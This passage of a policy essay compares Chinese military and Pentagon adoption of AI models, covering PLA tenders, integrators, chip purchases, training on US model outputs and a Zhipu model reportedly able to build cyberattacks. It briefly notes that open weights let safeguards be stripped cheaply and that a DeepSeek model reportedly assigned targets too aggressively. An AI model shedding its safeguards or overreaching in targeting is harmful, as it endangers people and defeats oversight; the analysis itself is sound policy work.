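The PLA also seems to want a choice of models, as the Pentagon now does. An October 2024 notice called for models from one lab, Zhipu, on a military office network. By May 2026, another project called for offline use of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarizes the House investigation.

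A procurement request doesn't prove that the military received a working system, however, and the known numbers are small. In 2025, Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of DeepSeek notices over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, and describes adoption as still at an early stage. Chinese military researchers also had doubts, including that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

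Like the Pentagon, the PLA relies on integrators. Private firms have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek into military tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers mainly around Huawei chips and may do classified work. But a CSET study found that state-owned companies led military AI procurement overall in 2023 and 2024. The study covered 2,857 contract awards to 1,560 organizations, according to Army Recognition, so the PLA has many possible suppliers.

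There is less evidence that the PLA works directly with the labs. The House investigation found that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and didn't report what the visitors discussed. OpenAI, by contrast, has signed an agreement to place its engineers with the American military.

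American law already lets the government put defense orders first, so The Cipher Brief exaggerates the difference when it claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow" while the United States would have to pass a bill. An order from Beijing also wouldn't produce more chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory was trying to buy just 16 Nvidia H100s, according to McFaul and Bresnick, though they caution that public documents can't show how many American chips the PLA uses in total. Chinese authorities could probably compel a reluctant researcher more easily than American ones could, which might matter more than how quickly either government could issue its first order.

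China could also gain from a long war because its chip production might suffer less than America's supply from Taiwan, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues. Its military researchers can narrow the gap further by training systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which they have already done, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In a war, Washington would probably press the labs to find and block these users, which would occupy some of the labs' security staff.

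The gap may already be small in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is a Zhipu model that, in September 2026, could reportedly build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. That lag is only a month shorter, but Zhipu published its model's weights, so the PLA could use it immediately and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

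Chinese procurement is already used to argue for faster American adoption in peacetime. A CSET study of PLA tenders urges American leaders to reform defense purchasing in response to China's use of prototypes and rapid acquisition. In a war, what the Pentagon wanted from the labs would depend on what China did. If the PLA gave adequate models to thousands of units, the Pentagon would want more inference, and its existing ties to the labs would help wherever it had enough secure servers. If a Chinese lab produced a much better hacking model four months into the war, the Pentagon would want American labs to build a better one, and it would need their training chips and researchers.
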